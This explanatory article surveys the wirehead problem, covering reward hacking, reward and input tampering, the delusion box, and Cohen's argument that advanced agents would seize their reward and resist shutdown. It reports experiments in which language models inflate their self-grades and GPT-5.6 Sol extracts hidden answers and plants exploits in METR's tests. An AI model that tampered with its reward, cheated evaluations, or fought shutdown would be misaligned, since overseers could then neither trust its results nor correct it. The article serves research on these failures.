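# The Wirehead Problem: Reward Tampering, Self-Improvement, Many-Agent Designs and the Limits of Machine Self-Knowledge

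## What is the wirehead problem?

Designers of artificial intelligence often steer a machine with a number that rises when the machine does its task well. A capable machine may find it easier to raise the number directly than to do the task. It can rewrite the program that calculates the number or falsify the program's inputs, leaving the task undone. This is the wirehead problem, and researchers call the behaviour reward tampering or wireheading, a name that comes from rats with wires in their brains.

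The rats belonged to the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds let a rat with an electrode in its brain loose in an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last shock. Later tests used a Skinner box, a chamber where an animal works a lever to get a reward, with the current as the reward. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the finding as positive reinforcement, meaning that the current made the rats repeat whatever had brought it on.

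Some of Olds's rats pressed the lever as often as 5,000 times an hour and kept going for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook figure based on a 1956 article by Olds. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) reports that the rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early.

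Yampolskiy traces the word "wirehead" to these experiments, but it seems to have reached computer science through science fiction. In Larry Niven's story *Death by Ecstasy*, a detective finds an old friend dead and shrivelled in an armchair, with a small transformer on his head and a cord running from it to the wall socket. SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging* dates the story to January 1969, under its earlier title "The Organleggers". Niven uses the phrase "current addict" there, and who first wrote "wirehead" is uncertain. In a message-board thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, one reader reports finding the word in a 1973 Niven story but not in the 1969 one. Another credits William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959), without giving a page. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, lists the word in its entry *wirehead* as "probably" from science-fiction slang for a person addicted to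 brain stimulation.

### Rewards, policies and utility functions

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a rat, a robot or a program. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a number called the *reward signal* at each step and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as it can. Its *policy* is the rule that maps its situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action.

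Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid world as their example. The agent walks about pushing rocks and diamonds, and its designers want diamonds in a goal area. At each time step *t* the reward is

*R*ₜ = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these rewards over the whole episode. Textbook theory assumes that the designer has chosen the rewards so that finishing the task earns the largest total. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption and distinguish the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task, from the *observed* reward, which the agent actually receives. A computer calculates the observed reward from information that sensors or people supply. If the agent can affect the computer, the sensors or the people, the observed reward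 can rise while the intended reward falls.

A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a value to states or histories of the world, and an agent that has one ranks its options by the value of the outcomes it predicts. The utility function is part of the agent's planning, whereas the reward signal comes from outside it. A designer can build an agent whose utility is its total reward, but the two can also differ, and much of the hope of curing wireheading depends on the difference between them. *Self-modification* means an agent changing its own program, policy or goals.

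### Cold thermometers and false primes

Tim Tyler's undated video essay *The Wirehead Problem* illustrates the problem with two examples. In one, someone builds a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, to cool the planet. The builder gives it access to a range of thermometers and tells it to minimise their readings. The machine may find that the best way to do this is to put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen, which would leave the planet as warm as before.

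Tyler's other machine is meant to find as many prime numbers as possible. Its utility function refers to a counter of the primes found so far. The machine could test candidates for divisibility, which is slow, or write a larger value into the counter, which is fast and scores better. Nothing in the utility function as written favours the slow way. Tyler asks how a builder could tell a self-modifying machine that the primes matter rather than the counter, and he thinks the answer is far from trivial.

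Both machines engage in *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in any way the designer did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls it a generalisation of the wirehead problem, because an agent can also hack a reward without touching the machinery behind it. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners did this by circling indefinitely, hitting the same targets to add to its score and never completing the course. The score was genuine under the rules of the game, but the designers had picked a poor rule.

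Tampering goes further, and the grid world helps distinguish its two forms. The reward is *a* × diamonds + *b* × rocks, and the designers intend *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. An agent that breaks into the reward program and sets *b* to 1 can push one diamond and three rocks into the goal area and observe a reward of 4, when the intended reward is −2. This is *reward-function tampering*, in which the agent changes the rule that turns information about the world into reward. The agent could instead leave the program alone and disguise the three rocks as diamonds, so that the camera over the goal area detects four diamonds and the observed reward is again 4. This is *input tampering*, in which the rule is intact but the information it reads is false. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and tampers with its input by switching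 off its own vision.

Tyler's thermometers are a clear case of input tampering. The prime-finder is harder to classify because its counter can be described either as an input that the utility function reads or as the output of a program that tallies primes. Under the first description, the machine has falsified an input. Under the second, it has committed reward-function tampering, which Everitt and colleagues take to include tampering with the reward program's output.

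### Barometers and domes

It is also unclear where wireheading ends. Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising air pressure. It might rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what goes on the wire. It might also take over all the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in extra air. Armstrong considers all of these clear wireheading. If the AI instead fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really does rise all over the planet, and he no longer thinks the word fits, even though the result is a terrible failure for anyone who wanted better weather.

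He explains that the carbon dioxide changes the world on the same scale as the goal, whereas the other schemes work on something much smaller than the atmosphere. So he proposes that an agent wireheads when, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that people meant to track the goal, and the channel no longer tracks it afterwards. This definition depends on what counts as "narrow", which he admits takes judgement. If the domes grew and merged until a single dome covered the Earth, plain wireheading would have become an eccentric way of achieving the goal, with no obvious point at which it changed. Whether an agent is wireheading also depends on the goal, since an agent that seizes the scoreboard has done nothing wrong if all anyone wanted was a high score.

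One commenter on Armstrong's essay objected that no reasonably simple utility function would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes, so real agents might never produce these borderline cases. That is a fair point about what agents would do, but it doesn't settle how to classify a medium-sized dome if one appeared.

Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" more narrowly, for direct tampering with the source code or output of the reward program. They distinguish it from *feedback tampering*, where the agent interferes with the way people train or update that program. In their example, an agent works out how to send itself a forged software update from its manufacturer, with a reward function that is always at its maximum. They class both as reward-function tampering and analyze input tampering separately. By their definition, an AI that rewrites its reward counter is a wirehead, but one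 that puts domes over barometers is not. Another of Armstrong's commenters, who preferred to speak of kinds of tampering, translated Armstrong's broader sense as "tampering with goal measurement".

Another commenter doubted that these distinctions matter beyond vocabulary, since every kind of reward hacking has the same remedy, a reward function that matches what people really want. The reply was that different failures may need different remedies, and the examples support this. Locking the reward program may stop an agent from editing it, but won't stop the agent from putting a thermometer in liquid nitrogen. A better scoring rule would have kept the CoastRunners boat on course, but wouldn't help against an agent that can overwrite the score. The broad sense of wireheading is the useful one for asking whether a machine can resist it, because even a machine that guards its reward rule perfectly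 has not resisted wireheading if it then fools its own sensors.

### What a resistant machine would need

Tyler considers two simple defences and rejects both. Builders could wall off the utility function from the machine, but he expects this barrier to fail because it stands between a very intelligent agent and the thing it is trying to maximise. They could also make the machine feel revulsion at altering its goals, but then it would have a motive to hire somebody else to alter them. Yampolskiy thinks that hiding or hardwiring the reward function will probably work for early systems of less than human ability, but that it will backfire with superintelligent ones.

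Tyler recommends a machine that has no motive to tamper. He says such a machine must evaluate any change to its goals by its current goals, and that those goals must accurately represent the state of the world it is supposed to bring about.

The prime-finder shows why both requirements are needed. Suppose the machine's goal is to find primes, and it is considering an edit that would change this goal to "examine as many numbers as possible". Without the edit, it will find 1,000 primes tomorrow. With the edit, it will find none and examine a million numbers. If it scores the edited future by the new goal, the edit scores a million against 1,000, and the machine prefers it. If it scores both futures by its present goal, as Tyler requires, the edit scores zero against 1,000, and the machine leaves its goal alone. But if the machine's goal is instead a high reading on the counter, it can judge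 every proposed change by that goal and still write a huge number into the counter, because its goal was wrong from the start. Tyler therefore sees the main difficulty as making goals refer to the world. In the thermometer case, a builder would have to give the machine a sophisticated grasp of what temperature is and how instruments measure it.

He admits that the case for such a machine is incomplete. He knew of little direct experimental evidence on the question, and of no rigorous proof that real systems will behave as if their goals were stable once they can modify themselves. Yampolskiy is more pessimistic in his survey. He considers wireheading by self-improving machines above a certain level of capacity to be an unsolved problem, and notes that many people believe otherwise.

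### The busy wirehead

Some machines that wirehead are merely useless. One example is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries and revise its own heuristics. Yampolskiy recounts that it once changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted for as much as making new discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night. If all wireheads were like this, the problem would concern only engineers and investors, because nobody would pay for such machines.

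But a state of high reward may take work to maintain. Tyler compares this to heroin addiction. Addicts have short-circuited their own pleasure but still need money for the next dose, which some get through crime. Similarly, an agent that maximises its total future reward and has taken control of its reward signal loses a great deal if people switch it off or repair the signal. It therefore has a reason to stop them, which gets stronger the further ahead it plans. Yampolskiy's examples include a machine that subdues or even kills people to keep unchallenged control over its reward channel, and one that converts matter on a cosmic scale into computer memory to store an ever larger number for its reward. Hoarding memory in this way depends on a reward without a ceiling, but even an agent that already receives the maximum at every step gains by guarding its reward signal so that the rewards continue.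 An agent that cared only about its next reward would have little reason to do either.

These scenarios are arguments about very capable machines, and they assume a lot about how such machines would plan. They also make a solution more important, and people have placed their hopes in two. The first is self-improvement. Tyler credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, two early writers on self-improving machines, with the idea that an agent able to rewrite itself would protect its goals, since changing them would look like a loss judged by its current goals. The second is to have many agents. Policing usually keeps counterfeiters and frauds in the minority in human society, and a population of agents might similarly catch its wireheads or outcompete them. But a machine seems to need to understand itself to improve itself safely, and logicians since Kurt Gödel have shown that a consistent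 formal reasoner can't prove everything about its own reliability. Does either solution work, and can either get around the limits on what a machine can know about itself?

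## When does an agent gain by tampering with its own reward?

Either solution would have to overcome the incentive to tamper, so it matters how strong that incentive is and which agents have it. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models*, prove that tampering always beats honest work under three assumptions. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step and receives observations of a world whose true state it can't see. In their model, the agent's reward depends only on these observations. An honest action changes the observations only by changing the world, while a tampering action changes them directly.

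Rewards in this model run from 0 to 1, and Africa and Ting assume that:

- tampering yields an expected reward of 1, whatever the state of the world;
- no honest action yields an expected reward above some number *r*, which is less than 1;
- the agent can tamper in every state.

The agent also discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γᵏ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

An agent that tampers at every step receives 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No step can give a reward above 1, so no policy can do better. If the agent instead works honestly for one step and then acts optimally, it receives at most *r* for that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) from everything after it. Tampering at that step and every later one would give it 1 plus the full γ/(1 − γ). The honest step therefore lowers its return by at least 1 − *r*, which is more than zero, so the optimal policy always tampers.

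With γ = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, permanent tampering is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One honest step followed by permanent tampering is worth at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, and permanent honesty at most 0.8 × 10 = 8. The honest step loses at least 0.2, and this minimum is the same for every γ, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward will tamper if it can do so at once. Africa and Ting use "wireheading" only for interference with how rewards are computed or observed. Their model covers false observations, but the proof uses only the sizes of the rewards, so it also applies to an agent that overwrites the reward itself.

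The second assumption fails if the reward rule already pays the maximum everywhere. Everitt and colleagues make an exception for this case because the agent has nothing to gain. The third assumption is more demanding, because real tampering may take preparation and carry some risk. Suppose the agent in the example has to spend a few steps breaking into the reward program and earns nothing meanwhile. Two steps of preparation reduce the value of tampering to 8.1, which is still more than the 8 it would get from honesty. Three steps reduce it to about 7.3, so honesty becomes the better choice. An agent that looks further ahead will accept a longer delay, up to 22 steps at γ = 0.99.

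Or suppose tampering is instant, but at each step there is a 3% chance that somebody notices and shuts the agent down for good. Permanent tampering is then worth about 7.9, so the agent again does better by staying honest. Supervision can make honesty the better choice, but it also gives the agent a reason to get rid of its supervisors, since tampering is worth 10 without them.

The lemma doesn't imply that a tampering agent neglects its task, either. Africa and Ting apply it to a language model that answers a question, grades its own answer and receives the grade as its reward. The lemma rules out honest grading. Since full marks bring the same reward whether the answer is careful or nonsense, the model has no reason to work on the answer.

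### The delusion box

Africa and Ting's agent has the tampering action from the start, but a real agent would have to discover it. It might also have a goal other than reward. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), consider both possibilities with a thought experiment. They place a *delusion box* between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent sends the box a program, which the box applies to the environment's output before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

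Their agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and gives simpler ones more weight. No real computer could do that much calculation. According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

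Ring and Orseau compare four agents. The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to output a reward of 1 forever. It will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *m* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone gives at most *P* × *m* + (1 − *P*), which assumes the agent would earn the maximum reward if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *m*), which is two-thirds if *m* is 0.5 and about 83% if *m* is 0.8.

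The *goal-seeking agent* judges from its observations whether it has achieved its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the goal would take ten real actions but three false observations would pass the test, the agent will use the box once *P* exceeds 1 in 128. The *prediction-seeking agent* scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. The real world is hard to predict, so the agent programs the box to output an easy sequence and predicts that.

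Only the *knowledge-seeking agent* has no lasting use for the box. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the world beyond the box from outputs it has requested. The other three agents value something that false observations can provide.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI. It resists delusion, but an agent whose only goal is to learn has no particular reason to fetch diamonds or clean an office. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems, and the statement about knowledge-seekers concerns an idealised agent that already knows how its environment works.

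They then let the environment overwrite the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal. In one special case, the environment can replace the reinforcement-learning agent with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always receives zero. While the original program survives, the agent can use the box to receive 1 at every step. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its program is intact, so the optimal agent behaves just like one whose only purpose is to survive. It can watch for danger while using the box, because here the box falsifies only its reward and lets the rest of its information through. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker can't do this, because they have to replace their view of the world with a false one.

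### Two paths to the same reward

The delusion box is one route to unearned reward, and Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to look for such routes in general. The diagrams show an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and other relevant facts as circles. Solid arrows lead from causes to effects, and dotted arrows lead into a decision from whatever the agent knows when making it. The agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises its observed reward. It can have such a goal only if the event lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards.

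In one version of their grid world of rocks and diamonds, the reward program starts with a mistake and pays for rocks instead of diamonds. The agent can walk over a tile that represents the user, which corrects the mistake. It can also step on two tiles that flip the weights for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1. The diagram has two paths from the agent's first action to its next reward:

first action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward

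first action → weights in the reward program → reward

The designers want the agent to earn its reward by the first path, through the state of the grid. The second path is reward-function tampering. An agent that maximises its observed reward will use both paths. It will set both weights to 1, then collect both rocks and diamonds.

In another version of the grid, the agent can tamper with its input. Its actions affect the accuracy of its camera, which affects the observation and therefore the reward. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view and then walk to the goal area. If the agent and the reward program share a camera, the fake diamonds also hide things the agent needs to see, which weakens the incentive to tamper. With separate cameras, the agent can fool the reward program and still see where it is going.

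A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one thing can affect another. If no path runs through the reward program, the agent has no instrumental goal to change it. If one does run through it, someone still has to work out whether the agent would gain by tampering. Africa and Ting's lemma supplies this kind of calculation.

### The number on the magic box

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably work out for itself how to tamper with its reward, do so, and then defend its control of the reward. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by starting with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, from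 0 to 1. The box is always right, so a badly written reward rule is not a concern. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

The agent has to learn where its reward comes from. One hypothesis, which Cohen calls the *distal* model because the box is far from the agent's computation, is that the reward equals the number on the box. The *proximal* model is that the reward equals the number the camera records. Both fit all the agent's past experience, since the two numbers have always matched. But the agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model.

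An agent that maximises reward under the proximal model has reason to control what the camera sees for as long as possible. Holding up a piece of paper wouldn't be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. Cohen's interviewer suggested that the agent could more easily alter its own code, but Cohen replied that it would still expect people to shut it down the next day. A pure maximiser would take more resources even if they only raised its chance of keeping the maximum reward for a million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. In a popular essay in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

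In Cohen's account, the argument rests on five assumptions. The first is that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. This is plausible when the agent has to learn what earns a reward as it works, though an agent might do a narrow task well without this reasoning. The second is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of an experiment. Cohen expects ordinary progress to produce such agents, but he has designed an agent that violates this assumption and thinks it might be safe for that reason.

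The third assumption, that the agent doesn't initially consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one, looks more open to challenge. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program. "I get a reward when I win at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and can be interfered with. He thinks the distal model loses much of this advantage when an agent works in the world and has to understand cameras and computers anyway, because the proximal model then adds little complexity.

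Cohen's interviewers proposed covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that the agent could then adopt a slightly different proximal model, in which the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has signalled that it doesn't count. He was still interested in whether builders could make the proximal models so complicated that the agent ignored them.

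The fourth assumption is that experiments are easy to run, which seems likely for a clever agent with many possible actions and unlikely for one that can only move chess pieces. The fifth is that an agent can gain lasting control over its reward. If it can't, it still has a motive to tamper, but the catastrophe doesn't follow.

### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

Most of these assumptions concern what an agent believes about its reward. But someone can believe a drug would be intensely pleasant and still not want to take it. The central claim of Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is that training an agent with reward need not make it want reward.

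Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. He doubts that training usually produces one. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and these were probably about trash, bins and how to grasp things. Later the robot works out that the button causes the reward. In Turner's view it still has no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about getting rewards. If the robot cares about trash, it also has a reason not to press the button, because it can predict that doing so would strengthen button-pressing and that less trash would reach the bin as a result.

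Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only rewarded object is also the only red one, an agent that prefers red objects will earn as much reward as one that prefers reward itself.

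Textbook theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that these theorems don't apply to real agents, which can't try everything and would soon kill themselves if they did. In value iteration, for example, a large reward in one state raises the estimated value of the states that lead to it, and then of the states that lead to those. If cocaine on the other side of the world carried a big enough reward, the resulting policy would be to travel there and take it.

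Turner objects to the further premise that the agent follows the policy that is optimal for its observed reward, not to Africa and Ting's three assumptions. The lemma shows that this policy tampers, but not that training would produce it. Ring and Orseau build the same premise into their first agent by making reward its utility, and Cohen relies on it when he has the agent choose its actions by predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, would kill everyone and wirehead unless its reward were something like a constant, but he doesn't think real trained agents approach AIXI as they improve.

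Without this premise, tampering becomes less likely, but people could still lose control of the reward. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope says an AI might take over the button to stop people from using it to change the AI's values. Pope regards this as seeking power rather than reward, though people trying to get the button back might not see a difference.

Defenders of the original argument reply that Turner's claim is too narrow. In a note added in 2023, he said that his essay addresses *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it has received. Cohen describes a different kind of agent, which predicts the results of its actions and picks those with the highest predicted reward. Turner does suggest in the essay that its main lessons extend to such agents, but his argument for this is much thinner. *When is reward ever the optimization target*,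 a question posted on the forum LessWrong, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones.

Whether an agent gains by tampering with its reward may also depend on when it stops learning. *Two notions of a goal*, another LessWrong essay, separates the optimisation that shapes an agent during training from the optimisation the agent carries out when it acts. Only the second continues if training ends before deployment, but if the agent keeps learning, an action that happens to raise the reward can become a habit at any time.

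This last possibility doesn't require an agent that wants reward. Turner acknowledges that if an AI presses the button by chance early in training, the reward will make it more likely to do so again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can understand what pressing it would do. That is practical for a physical button but harder for a language model that grades its own work, because the grade is part of its output. Africa and Ting trained two such models on the grades the models gave themselves, using REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner's note names, and the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

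## What have AI systems done when they could reach their own score?

Africa and Ting note that theorists have discussed wireheading at length but that there are few demonstrations of it. In their own experiment, they trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The three tasks were deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run cycled through 100 examples over 500 rounds. In every round the model produced some text and received a reward. If the reward was higher than a running average of earlier ones, the algorithm made that text more likely.

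The experiment had three conditions. In the *Control* condition, the model only answered, and its reward was the measured quality of the answer. In the *Honest* condition, it answered and then graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the measured quality. In the *Selfgrade* condition, the grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so if grades were higher under Selfgrade, the likely cause is that the grade determined the reward.

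Llama's summaries are the clearest case. Under Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality stayed near 0.05. Under Control, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define *grade inflation* as the average grade minus the average quality, and for summaries it reached about 0.92 under Selfgrade. But inflation was already about 0.55 under Honest, where a high grade brought no reward, so making the grade the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of it.

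Even the 0.37 is not all due to higher grades. Inflation also rises when summaries get worse, and Llama's were worse under Selfgrade than under Control. Africa and Ting measured quality with ROUGE, which counts overlaps in wording with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low mark. This may explain some of the apparent overconfidence under Honest. The Honest condition also did nothing to correct overconfident grades, since accurate grading earned no reward either.

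Inflation under Selfgrade was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that when a task is vague, a model can expect less from honest work, so the certain reward from a high grade becomes attractive sooner. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that a grade can't go above 1, so a model that gets 80% of its answers right can't inflate by more than 0.20.

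Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades and still got about 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the tampering as two sources of reward that add up. That explanation seems wrong for this condition, where correct sums earned no reward. More likely, Mistral could already do much of the arithmetic, and training on its own grades did little to discourage correct answers.

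This counts as input tampering, because the model supplied false grades while the rule that set the reward equal to the grade stayed intact. It is a very mild kind, since the experimenters had made the grade part of the model's output and the model didn't have to break into anything. Africa and Ting acknowledge this, and they say that larger models might resist giving themselves false grades or do it more subtly. The result doesn't count against Turner, because training of this kind would push the grades up whether or not reward was the model's goal.

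It seems fairly clear that builders should avoid training a model on grades it gives itself, especially when those grades are hard to check. Separating the grades from the reward removed much of the inflation on summaries and nearly all of it on the other two tasks. Africa and Ting doubt that this will always be enough. A model that understood how people use its grades might inflate them to influence whether people trust or deploy it, even if the grades didn't affect its reward.

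### A reward with a ceiling

Under Selfgrade, tampering was the best policy available. A low ceiling on the reward that an agent can seize might prevent this by making it not worth abandoning the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests this idea with a reward modelled on hunger.

His agents act in MiniGrid, a set of small computer-generated rooms. In the main task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for reaching the goal is at most 1, and it is smaller if the agent is slow. The agent also has three numerical "needs": to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need starts every episode at 0.5, rises at every step and falls when the agent does what that need calls for. The agent's total *drive*, *D*, is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

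At each step the agent receives the fall in its drive as an extra reward, which is negative if the drive has risen. Over an episode of *T* steps these rewards add up to

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ, with *t* = *T* at the end.

The intermediate terms cancel. Drive can't be negative, so no agent can collect more total reward than its starting drive of 0.75. Discounting future rewards doesn't raise this limit.

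Metoyer then gave some agents a button that sets all three needs to zero. An agent that presses it on the first step collects the whole 0.75 at once. Later presses only recover what the agent has lost since the previous press as its needs grew. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is input tampering, because the button changes the needs used to calculate the reward.

The button kept most agents from solving their tasks. Metoyer trained them with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. In the first task, 71 of 80 runs were solved without a working button, compared with 2 of 80 with one, starting from the same random seeds. The 80 runs pool four settings, and in one of them only 11 of 20 agents succeeded without the button. In a second task, the agent has to fetch a ball from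 behind a locked door. All 20 runs solved it without the button, and none of 20 did with it.

Africa and Ting's lemma can't explain this, because it assumes that tampering gives the maximum reward at every step. Here tampering gives 0.75 in total, and an agent can also get the task reward. Suppose each need grows by 1/160 per step, one of the rates Metoyer used, and the agent presses once and then walks a typical shortest path of 17 steps to the goal. It gets about 0.98 for the task and keeps nearly all of the 0.75, for a total of about 1.7. An agent that never reaches the goal gets at most 0.75.

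Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task. With the button available and future rewards discounted by 1% per step, the best solution he found for each layout of the main task was worth at least 1.46. These solutions pressed the button once or twice and still reached the goal, as an ideal maximiser of the reward would. The trained agents typically earned between 0.69 and 0.72 on the same layouts. They scored badly on the reward they were trained on, so this is a failure of learning.

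Instead, the agents acted almost at random. Depending on the setting, they collected the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in at most 17%. The entropy of their policies, a measure of unpredictability, had medians between 1.84 and 1.94, close to the 1.946 that results from choosing evenly among all seven actions. An agent choosing evenly would press the button on about 14% of steps. Agents with slowly growing needs pressed it less often than that, and agents with faster-growing needs pressed it more often.

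Metoyer's untested explanation is that the button's frequent rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal, which would have taught the agent the task. An agent that picks actions at random will hit the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and collects most of the available relief. The training logs fit this account. Half the agents had reached the goal by about step 27,000 of their 2 million training steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it. The rest seem to have reached the goal by chance without learning how to get there.

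"Wireheading" slightly overstates what happened, because the button did more to stop the agents from learning the task than to teach them a habit of pressing it. The effect still matters to a designer. In one setting, the hunger reward helped agents learn the task when there was no button, but left them worse off than the task reward alone when they could satisfy their hunger directly by pressing one. With the hunger reward and no button, 20 of 20 agents solved the task, compared with 11 of 20 with the task reward alone and 1 of 20 with the hunger reward and the button.

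Charging for each press restored the task:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer calculated that, in a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. Penalties above and below that threshold had very different effects, though he tested none between 0.01 and 0.1. He had predicted that agents would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1 and that only 3 of 20 would solve the task. He recorded his predictions before training and reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed, which makes the paper easier to trust, although readers have only his word for the timing.

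Metoyer used only one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout, and never varied the setting that encourages random exploration. That matters a good deal because the puzzling result is an agent that keeps acting randomly. He worked out the optimal behaviour after the experiments, and for an agent that sees the whole room, while the real agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch. An error in his code also kept the reward from registering door openings during each training environment's first episode, and he can't say how much this affected learning. The ceiling of 0.75 holds regardless, but the experiments don't show how far the collapse extends to other algorithms or settings.

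### Reading the answer key

Language models can reach their scores in more ways than pressing a button, and not all of those ways are tampering. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. They list this as ordinary reward hacking, but under the broader sense of wireheading it is input tampering, because the robot falsified the picture its reward depended on. If a model instead finds the answers to a test and copies them, the scorer works properly and reads the true answer. The model has cheated, and has hacked its reward if the score serves as a reward, but it hasn't tampered with the score.

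According to Metoyer's summary, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained in environments they could game can generalise to tampering with their own reward. If this holds widely, developers who tolerate petty reward hacking during training may also be teaching models to tamper with their reward.

Language models now cheat often enough to spoil measurements. This happened in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

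METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. By this definition, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

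The estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how METR counts those attempts. METR usually marks them as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. METR also tried discarding the attempts, which gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

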